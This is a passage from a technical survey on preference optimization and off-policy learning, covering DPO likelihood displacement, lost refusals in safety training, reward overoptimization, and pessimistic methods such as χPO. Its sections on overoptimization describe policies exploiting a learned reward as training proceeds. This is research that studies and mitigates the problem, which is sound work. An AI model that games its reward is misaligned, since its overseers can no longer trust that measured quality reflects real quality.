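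Sachdeva and colleagues compared the remedies on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of credit-card transactions. They trained a network as the logging policy, varied how random it was, and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Plain IPS got worse as the number of unsupported actions grew, and much worse when rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Forbidding unsupported actions also did badly, probably because it often excluded the best action. Policy restriction and doubly robust estimation did well on both datasets. When they hid some input features from the reward predictor, doubly robust estimation lost much of its accuracy, while policy restriction, which uses no predictor, was unaffected.

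Policy restriction reached 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 43% of the actions unsupported and 84.7% with 81% unsupported. The paper labels these figures as error rates, but the method that picks the best policy in hindsight scores highest, so they must be accuracies. The cut-off at 0.01 also capped importance weights at 100. A real log is likely to contain both missing items and very rare ones, which makes $\hat S$ noisier.

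### How DPO can make a preferred response less likely

IPS treats an unlogged output as if its reward were zero. The DPO loss has no term for unlogged responses, so their probabilities change only because the same network computes the probabilities of all responses.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its *hidden vector*. Each possible next token has its own vector, and the model scores the token by the inner product of the two vectors. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose annotators prefer "No" to "Never", and nobody has rated "Yes". Suppose also that the token vectors differ along a single direction, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training then moves the hidden vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is positive. A move of size 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by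 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

The table compares this with a model that can adjust each token's score separately. The loss uses $\beta=0.1$, and the reference probabilities are those before training.

| | Before training | Separate scores | Shared direction, move of 1 | Shared direction, move of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 60% | 75% | 28% | 5% |
| Never (rejected) | 20% | 9% | 3% | 0.2% |
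| Yes (unrated) | 20% | 15% | 69% | 95% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.598 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 1.33 |

The second and third columns have the same loss, although one model mostly answers "No" and the other mostly answers "Yes". "Never" is more emphatic than "No", so training a model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

Pan and colleagues warn that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. This is compatible with the example, in which unlogged responses can gain a lot of probability but training does not favor the good ones.

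### Similar pairs and lost refusals

Several groups had already noticed that preferred responses could become less probable when Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They named the effect likelihood displacement and called it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

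In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% and that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this shift was harmless because variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts. Researchers had previously attributed such drops to large datasets, long responses or limited model capacity, but none of these applies to a single prompt with one-word answers.

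For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the hidden vectors. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2.$$

If $H^+=(3,1)$ and $H^-=(4,1)$, the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If $H^-=(1,3)$ instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, so the second pair should cause less displacement. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, and it sets some coefficients to 1 even though they vary.

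In practice, CHES nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each set. The probability of preferred responses fell more with higher scores and rose with the lowest scores. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Calculating CHES takes one pass of the model over the data, so a developer can do it before training.

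Their most worrying experiment used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Since the models wrote their own training data, the reference policy was also the logging policy. Matching the two policies therefore does not prevent displacement.

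Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting point. Adding a term that imitates the preferred responses also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Filtering has to remove most of the data, however, because the refusal rate fell again when more than about 15% of the pairs were kept. Collecting pairs that differ clearly, such as one refusal and one harmful answer, would often be better.

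### Later explanations and remedies

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute this shift in probability to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity differently. Other recent work looks at the loss itself.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. With $t=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, this penalty is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,t\log t$ over all responses. They prove that a penalty covering only the logged responses leads to the same DPO loss. But $t\log t$ falls from 0 to −0.37 as $t$ drops from 1 to 0.37, so the restricted penalty decreases when logged responses become less likely. In the full KL divergence, increases from other responses outweigh this decrease. If some unlogged response has at least as high a reward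 as the logged ones, the best policy under the restricted penalty gives every logged response at most 37% of its reference probability. The proof shows that the DPO loss allows displacement, but it doesn't show that training will produce it.

Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at $t=1$. The implicit reward becomes $\beta(\log t)/t$. In their experiment, of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass over the data, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

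Another explanation is the *squeezing effect*, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies to unexpected behaviour in DPO on another policy's data. When training pushes a token down, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and one large step pushes down the last. The probabilities become 81%, 18% and 1%, so the most likely token gains and even the middle one loses. If the preferred and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, the upward push on the preferred one compensates for this. Once the two responses have diverged, the downward push is no longer offset in this way.

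*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports squeezing in a 410-million-parameter model trained with DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that squeezing grows fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids regions of sharp curvature.

Displacement may also affect only a few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how much DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. One such drop makes a response 22,000 times less likely even if every other token stays the same. This helps to explain why a model's writing can improve while its preferred training responses become much less likely. Their method,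 N-DPO, penalizes changes in the total probability of the two responses, adjusted for length:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Im and colleagues report that it reduced displacement and improved both writing quality and general benchmark scores.

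The most extreme failures come from losses that compare average log-probabilities per token. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B with such a loss to rank descriptions of driving behaviour. The model put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, yet almost every text it generated ended up repeating the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed in a similar way. The cause was a nearly identical shift in the hidden vectors at every position, for good and bad responses alike. In the four collapsed runs they examined, this shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both kinds of response but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so the loss barely changed.

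Standard DPO did not collapse, even with three times the training. Li and colleagues explain this by the gap at which each loss stops having much effect. The gradient of a logistic loss is nearly zero once the scaled gap reaches 5. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the response, so at $\beta=0.1$ and 182 tokens it reaches that point at a gap of 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 per token. The per-token loss, with $\beta=0.12$, needs a gap of about 42. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. N-DPO did not fully solve the problem either, since 78% of the probability lost by other tokens still went to a single token. Removing half of the shared shift's effect on the token scores stopped the repetition in the first model, which is strong evidence that the shift was the cause.

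### Overoptimization in direct preference training

Overoptimization first became a research topic in reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimized policies against the second model and measured the gold reward. For reinforcement learning, they found a curve of the form

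$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

which rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. If $a$ is twice $b$, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 7.4, and beyond about 55 the policy is worse than the starting model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With a weak penalty, models usually did best after a quarter of the first pass over the data and then got worse as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model got worse soonest, and the squared loss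 was the most stable. The curve of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so these results give little support for the exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that probability moves to unrated responses because the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of logged responses. When two annotators disagree about which response in a pair is better, a policy can minimize the loss exactly even if it puts 99.8% of its probability on an unrated response.

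Newer measurements confirm the pattern. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries at $\beta=0.01$ and had GPT-4 compare it with the same model before training. They also tested χPO, the variant of DPO with a χ² penalty:

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

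SquaredPO is clearly the most stable, but it hardly improves on the starting model. This may be because its implicit reward peaks when a response is $e\approx2.7$ times as likely as under the reference model, which is a tiny change for a long text. Raising a preferred response's probability further does not increase the reward.

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. As the KL divergence grew under DPO, accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising, but the win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. GRPO with a reward model showed no such decline over the range they tested, though DPO had the higher win rate at small KL divergences. This suggests that direct human comparisons work better near the reference model, and that feedback on fresh samples becomes important further away. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment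 Algorithms with Importance Sampling* cites experiments in which methods trained on fixed data deteriorated more than those that generate fresh samples.

He and colleagues therefore add fresh samples to DPO. Their method scores each sample with the model's own implicit reward, which contributes

$$(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

to the update. They report better results than DPO and several reinforcement-learning methods. But these scores contain no new human judgment. If $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, the term reinforces whatever has already become more likely, and in the earlier example that is "Yes". If $\beta_2$ is larger, the term is an ordinary KL penalty on fresh samples and would pull "Yes" back down.

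### True zeros and texts that never came up

The comparison between the two fields seems to fail for outputs with zero probability. A recommender often has items with a propensity of exactly zero, while a softmax gives every text some probability. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives an unlogged response zero probability, so does the model trained with DPO, but this guarantee seldom applies to language models.

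In a finite log, the distinction between very little support and none hardly matters. Suppose the target policy gives 50% of its probability to a group of responses that the logging policy produces one time in a million. A log of 10,000 rows has a 99% chance of containing none of them, and the importance weights then average about 0.5, just as if the group had no support. In the other 1% of logs, a single row typically has a weight of about 500,000, and these rare large weights keep IPS right on average.

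The remedies apply only loosely to language models. Restricting a language model to logged responses would be useless, since it has to answer new prompts. Extrapolating rewards corresponds to scoring new samples with a reward model. Restricting the policies is the closest match. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping and an added imitation term as ways of training within a smaller class of policies.

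Recommender systems and language models differ most in how easily a developer can see where the probability went. A shop that can still run its old policy can add up the probability its new policy gives to every unsupported item. A language-model developer can't do this for all possible texts, but can generate a thousand responses and read them before any user sees one.

### What to monitor during training

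| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses | on held-out pairs, plotted separately | both fall steadily |
| KL divergence from the reference model | average log-ratio on newly generated responses | it keeps growing while quality stalls |
| samples | new responses to a fixed set of prompts, compared with the reference model's | lower win rate, broken format, repetition, lost refusals |

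Accuracy on held-out pairs can't replace any of these. Across 17 versions of Llama-2, Li and colleagues found that the better a model ranked held-out pairs, the less often each of two reward models scored its writing above the base model's (rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79). These versions were trained with several losses, so the correlation doesn't mean that better ranking always harms writing.

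*Rethinking DPO* (2025) also tracks the combined probability of the two logged responses, which declined steadily under DPO. Falling log-probabilities alone are not a reason to stop training. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes the average log-ratio on those responses roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This value starts at zero and must fall as soon as the model changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved while the log-ratio fell.

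*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) illustrates why samples matter. DPO made human-written responses less likely in every combination of model and dataset. Yet the responses the models generated became more similar to human ones in three of four cases when training started from the unmodified models, and less similar in all four when it started from models already fine-tuned on human responses.

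Whether a curve shows displacement also depends on the starting point. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, describes as displacement a fall in the implicit reward of preferred responses from an earlier peak to about +2. Because the reward was still positive, these responses were still more likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues define displacement relative to the start of training, so by their definition this fall is not displacement.

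The KL divergence can distinguish between models that have the same loss. In the "No" and "Never" example, two such models had divergences of 0.06 and 0.57. The developer has to measure the divergence on new responses, because logged ones rarely include the texts that have gained probability. A high value shows that the model has changed a lot, but not whether its writing has improved.

Some checks on samples, such as whether they follow a required format, can run automatically. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a model had to output sound settings in a strict format. DPO with a weak penalty broke the format, while GRPO, which trains on fresh samples, kept it every time even without a penalty. In safety training, prompts where both training responses were refusals need the closest monitoring. Quality can peak within the first quarter of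 a pass over the data, so checking only at the end of each pass may be too late.

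## Adding pessimism where the data are thin

A developer can guard against unrated outputs through pessimism, which means assuming they are no better than the data can support. Pessimism counters a statistical effect that arises even when every estimate is right on average.

### Why the top-ranked output disappoints

Suppose the invented shop adds 100 kinds of gloves, each with a true click rate of 10%, and shows each kind to ten visitors. The scarf has 300 clicks from 1,000 views. There is a 72% chance that at least one kind of glove gets four or more clicks out of ten. If that happens and the shop promotes the item with the highest observed click rate, it replaces a scarf that gets clicks 30% of the time with gloves that get them 10% of the time, while expecting a rate of 40% or more.

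Every glove's click rate is an unbiased estimate, but choosing the highest one selects for luck as well as quality:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_y \hat r(y)\big]\;\ge\;\max_y\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(y)\big]$$

Decision analysts call this selection effect the optimizer's curse. It gets worse with more candidates and with fewer observations of each. A language model can generate a practically unlimited number of candidate responses, so training it against a learned reward partly selects for the responses whose quality the reward most overestimates.

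### Lower bounds in recommendation

Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, rank items by a low estimate of their reward instead of the most likely one:

$$\hat r(x,y)-\alpha\,s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. They predict rewards with ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients, because it has exact formulas for both quantities. If $\phi$ is the list of features of a user and item, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the rewards, then

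$$\hat r=\phi^\top A^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i r_i,\qquad s^2=\sigma^2\,\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi,\qquad A=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

When an item's identity is the only feature, $s$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{n_y+\lambda}$ for an item with $n_y$ views, so quadrupling the views roughly halves the deduction. With richer features, new gloves that resemble well-tested scarves get a smaller deduction than an item unlike anything in the log.

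In a wide range of simulated environments, this rule produced better recommendations than choosing the highest prediction. The gains were largest when the logging policy was not very random, the log was short and the catalogue was large. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that the best $\alpha$ can be hard to find.

The Yahoo news recommender of Li, Chu and colleagues instead added a bonus for uncertainty. That makes sense for a live system, which can show an article whose appeal is uncertain and learn from the result. A policy trained on a fixed log can't correct its estimates this way before release.

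### Lower bounds for ranked lists

With 1,000 items and ten positions there are about $10^{30}$ possible lists, and the log contains almost none of them. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, therefore compute lower bounds for single items and combine them with a model of how users read a list. For an item with $n$ views and $n_+$ clicks, one such bound is

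$$L(y)=\frac{n_+}{n}-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which exceeds the true click rate with probability at most $\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, gloves with four clicks in ten views have a lower bound of 0.01, and the scarf has one of 0.26. The gloves would need seven clicks in ten to overtake the scarf.

This formula assumes nothing about typical click rates. Cief and colleagues also offer a Bayesian version, which starts from a distribution of click rates across the catalogue, updates it with each item's clicks and views, and takes a low quantile of the result. For an item with one click in one view, the 2.5% quantile is 0.16 if all click rates were equally likely beforehand, but only 0.025 if the starting distribution is Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 10%. The starting distribution can be estimated from the log by choosing the one that makes the observed clicks most probable.

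In the *cascade model*, a user reads from the top and clicks on the first attractive item. If item $y_k$ is attractive with probability $\theta_{y_k}$, the chance of a click somewhere in the list is

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\theta_{y_k})\;\ge\;1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-L(y_k)\big).$$

The inequality holds whenever each $L$ is below its $\theta$. For example, one list might have two items with one click in one view each, and another might have two items with 500 clicks in 1,000 views each. The estimated chances of at least one click are 100% for the first list and 75% for the second. After negative item bounds are raised to zero, the lower bounds on these chances are 0 and 71%, so the pessimistic choice is the second list.

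The probability that at least one item bound fails is at most $\delta$ times the number of items. If none fails, the list bounds all hold too, however many lists there are. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence overall, $\delta$ has to be 0.00005, which makes each deduction only 1.8 times as large as it would be with $\delta = 0.05$. The same substitution works in a model where users may click several times and in one where attention depends only on position.

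On four real ranking datasets, the pessimistic methods outperformed both IPS-based optimizers and click models that ignored uncertainty. Cief and colleagues warn that lower bounds may not help if the estimates are poor everywhere. The bounds work best when the old system already showed good items often, as deployed systems usually do.

### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

A short argument explains why good items in the log are enough. Suppose $L(y)\le r(y)$ for every output, and the learner chooses the output $\hat y$ with the highest lower bound. Then for any other output $y$,

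$$r(\hat y)\ge L(\hat y)\ge L(y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(y)-r(\hat y)\le r(y)-L(y).$$

The shortfall against $y$ depends only on how precisely the log measures $y$, even if thousands of alternatives are poorly measured. For a learner that picks the highest *estimate*, the shortfall also includes the error in the estimate for $\hat y$, which may be the worst estimate in the catalogue.

The same distinction applies to whole policies. A *single-policy coverage guarantee* bounds how far the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$, and the bound depends only on that policy's coverage coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$. In an *all-policy coverage guarantee*, the bound depends on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce. If the shop showed the jacket half the time and one obscure item once in 10,000 views, the policy of always showing the jacket has a coefficient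 of 2, and the policy of always showing the obscure item has a coefficient of 10,000. In the usual bounds, the number of rows needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the coefficient. A learner with only the all-policy guarantee would therefore need 5,000 times as many rows to compete with the jacket policy as a learner with the single-policy guarantee.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman et al., 2021) states the general principle that we should choose the policy that acts optimally in the worst possible world. The paper shows why this can work even when the data are not informative about every policy, and supports the theory with experiments on a grid world and small video games.

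### χ²-preference optimization

Ridge regression provides a standard deviation for its estimates, but a large language model has no reliable equivalent for the reward of each response. Huang and colleagues therefore use the χ²-divergence, which measures the variance of the importance weights, as a proxy for uncertainty. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in DPO.

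Under the combined KL and χ² penalty described earlier, the best policy satisfies $r=\beta(z+\log z)+c$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $c$ is the same for every response to a prompt. A χ² penalty by itself can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where such an equation fails, which is why χPO keeps the KL term. DPO's logarithm therefore becomes the new *link function* $\phi(z)=z+\log z$, and the loss for a pair is

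$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\Big[\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\Big)-\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big),$$

where "clip" limits the difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$ for rewards between 0 and $R$.

The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote both responses and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. The class of policies $\Pi$ must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, and the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt must never differ by more than some $B$. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, for every comparison policy at once,

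$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;Be^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^*}+\frac{B^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{\beta\,n}.$$

This is a single-policy guarantee. With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi^*$, the shortfall is proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when $R=1$ and about 22,000 when $R=5$. It arises because, under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response nearly always wins, further comparisons provide little information about how much better it is.

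The proof treats χPO as if it had a reward model. Its implicit reward $\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ fits the comparisons, so reward differences are accurate on the reference model's responses, with some average squared error $\epsilon^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the section on penalties, the average error under another policy $\pi$ is at most about $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\epsilon$. The learned policy also maximizes its own implicit reward minus the combined penalty. Comparing it with $\pi^*$ on that objective gives, up to constants,

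$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\epsilon+\beta C^{\pi^*}+\Big(\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\epsilon-\beta C^{\hat\pi}\Big).$$

The bracket is a quadratic in $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$ that never exceeds $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, whatever the learned policy's coverage. A KL penalty instead subtracts at most $\beta\log C^{\hat\pi}$, which eventually grows more slowly than the square-root term, so the bracket has no upper limit. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bracket is at most 0.00025 under the χ² penalty. Under the KL penalty, it is at least 0.48 at a coverage coefficient of 22,000 and keeps growing as the coefficient rises.

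The single-policy guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues also consider general preferences, which may be circular, and look for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. They prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee in this setting, even with unlimited data and only two candidate preference models. Finding such a policy also requires data on its rivals.

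### Four outputs and a wrong reward model

Huang and colleagues compare DPO and χPO on a single prompt with four possible outputs. With $n=10$ pairs, the reference model gives them these probabilities:

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Reward in the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| filler | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

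The learner considers only these two sets of rewards. There is a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that neither rare output appears among the 20 logged responses. In that case, both sets fit the log equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

With $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/0.1}$:

- safe: $0.5\times e^{5}=74.2$
- good: $0.05\times e^{0}=0.05$
- bad: $0.05\times e^{10}=1{,}101.3$
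- filler: $0.4\times e^{0}=0.4$

The total is 1,176, so the bad output gets 1,101.3/1,176, or 93.7%, and the safe output gets 6.3%. The true value is 0.5 × 0.063 plus a negligible amount from the good output, or 0.032, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30 for the reference policy.

For χPO, each ratio solves $z+\log z=(\hat r-c)/0.1$, and $c$ must make the probabilities add up to 1. Trial and error gives $c\approx0.318$:

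| Output | $(\hat r-c)/0.1$ | Ratio $z$ | χPO probability | DPO probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 1.82 | 1.45 | 0.723 | 0.063 |
| good | −3.18 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| bad | 6.82 | 5.17 | 0.259 | 0.937 |
| filler | −3.18 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

The true value is 0.5 × 0.723 + 0.002 = 0.364. DPO has also lowered the probability of both outputs that appear in the log, an effect called likelihood displacement. χPO has raised the probability of the safe output.

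This comparison assumes that the learner picks the wrong rewards. With the right ones, DPO would earn 0.97 and χPO 0.62. If the two cases are equally likely, DPO averages 0.50 and χPO 0.49, so pessimism protects against the worst case here without improving the average. It improves the average if most rare outputs that look excellent are actually bad, as the selection effect suggests. If the learner picks the wrong rewards nine times out of ten, DPO averages 0.13 and χPO 0.39.

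A larger $\beta$ also helps DPO. With the wrong rewards, its best result is about 0.335, at $\beta\approx0.55$, not far below χPO's best of about 0.37. The difference matters more with more logged data. In a version with a second prompt, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall can shrink no faster than $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. At a million pairs, these rates give about 0.07 for DPO and 0.001 for χPO, ignoring constants.

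### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o compared the results with the dataset's own summaries on 512 prompts. These are the average win rates over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
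| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's performance degrades much less with long training and weak penalties, although it also declined after four passes at $\beta=0.05$. In the tests by Pipano and colleagues described earlier, χPO likewise declined more slowly than DPO but did no better after one pass.

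The experiment tests a modified version of the theorem's algorithm. Training with $z+\log z$ was sometimes unstable, so the researchers used $z^{a}+\gamma\log z$ and searched over $a$ and $\gamma$. DPO has neither parameter to tune. The listed settings appear to mean $a=\tfrac14$ in five of the six rows, which turns a ratio of 10,000 into 10. The resulting penalty is stronger than KL but weaker than χ², with a slower guaranteed rate of convergence.

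The original link function may be too strict for text. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under the combined penalty makes no response more than 21 times as likely as before. In a 100-token summary, this means each token's probability can rise by only 3% on average.

### DPO plus a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler remedy, which keeps DPO and adds an ordinary supervised loss that trains the model to imitate the reference model's responses. As Huang and colleagues explain, it starts from a game like the one behind the lowered baseline, in which an opponent picks the rewards:

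$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+\ell(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the log, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The learner moves first in this game, and Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for it.

Nobody can easily play this game with a language model, so the method reverses the order of moves. For fixed rewards $r$, the best policy is the familiar $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{r/\beta}$, and the expression in round brackets becomes

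$$\beta\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big].$$

Minimizing this expression plus $\ell$ is the same as minimizing the DPO loss plus a supervised loss.

Reversing the order is harmless if the class of reward functions is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two members. The class in the four-output example is not convex. Its two sets of rewards differ only in which rare output is the good one, and the reference model gives those two outputs the same probability. The supervised loss is therefore the same for the two resulting policies, so however heavily the developer weights it, the learner can still end up with the policy that earns 0.032.

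We can now add the average of the two reward functions to the class. This average gives 0.5 to the safe, good and bad outputs and 0 to the filler. It lowers the expression in round brackets from 0.41 to 0.15, so the method selects it. The resulting policy chooses the safe output 83% of the time and each rare one 8%, and its expected reward is 0.50, compared with 0.36 for χPO. In this example, the method's advantage over χPO therefore depends on the convexity assumption.

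Huang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for language models because averaging the outputs of two networks doesn't generally give the output of another network of the same size. Their counterexample disproves the guarantee for arbitrary classes, but it is weaker evidence about large networks, which can represent far more than two reward functions and could easily learn the average on four outputs. An imitation term can help in practice, as it did in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments.

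### Whether a KL penalty can be enough

Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Cao and colleagues, writing in 2026, keep the KL penalty and still prove a single-policy guarantee. The two results are compatible, because the later guarantee depends on the imitation term that a lowered baseline adds, not on the KL penalty alone. The theorems also make different assumptions:

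| | χPO | KL penalty with a lowered baseline |
|---|---|---|
| source of pessimism | χ² term in the penalty | imitation of the log |
| feedback | comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model | numerical rewards |
| who wrote the responses | the reference model | any logging policy whose outputs the reference model could produce |
| policy class | contains the best policy under the combined penalty | contains the best KL-penalized policy and suitable blends of any two members |
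| what the guarantee covers | plain reward | reward minus the KL penalty |
| growth with the comparison policy's χ²-divergence | square root if β is ideal, otherwise linear | linear |

The condition on blends is the same convexity assumption as before, because blending two policies by averaging their log-probabilities amounts to averaging their implicit rewards. Cao and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues need a similar condition.

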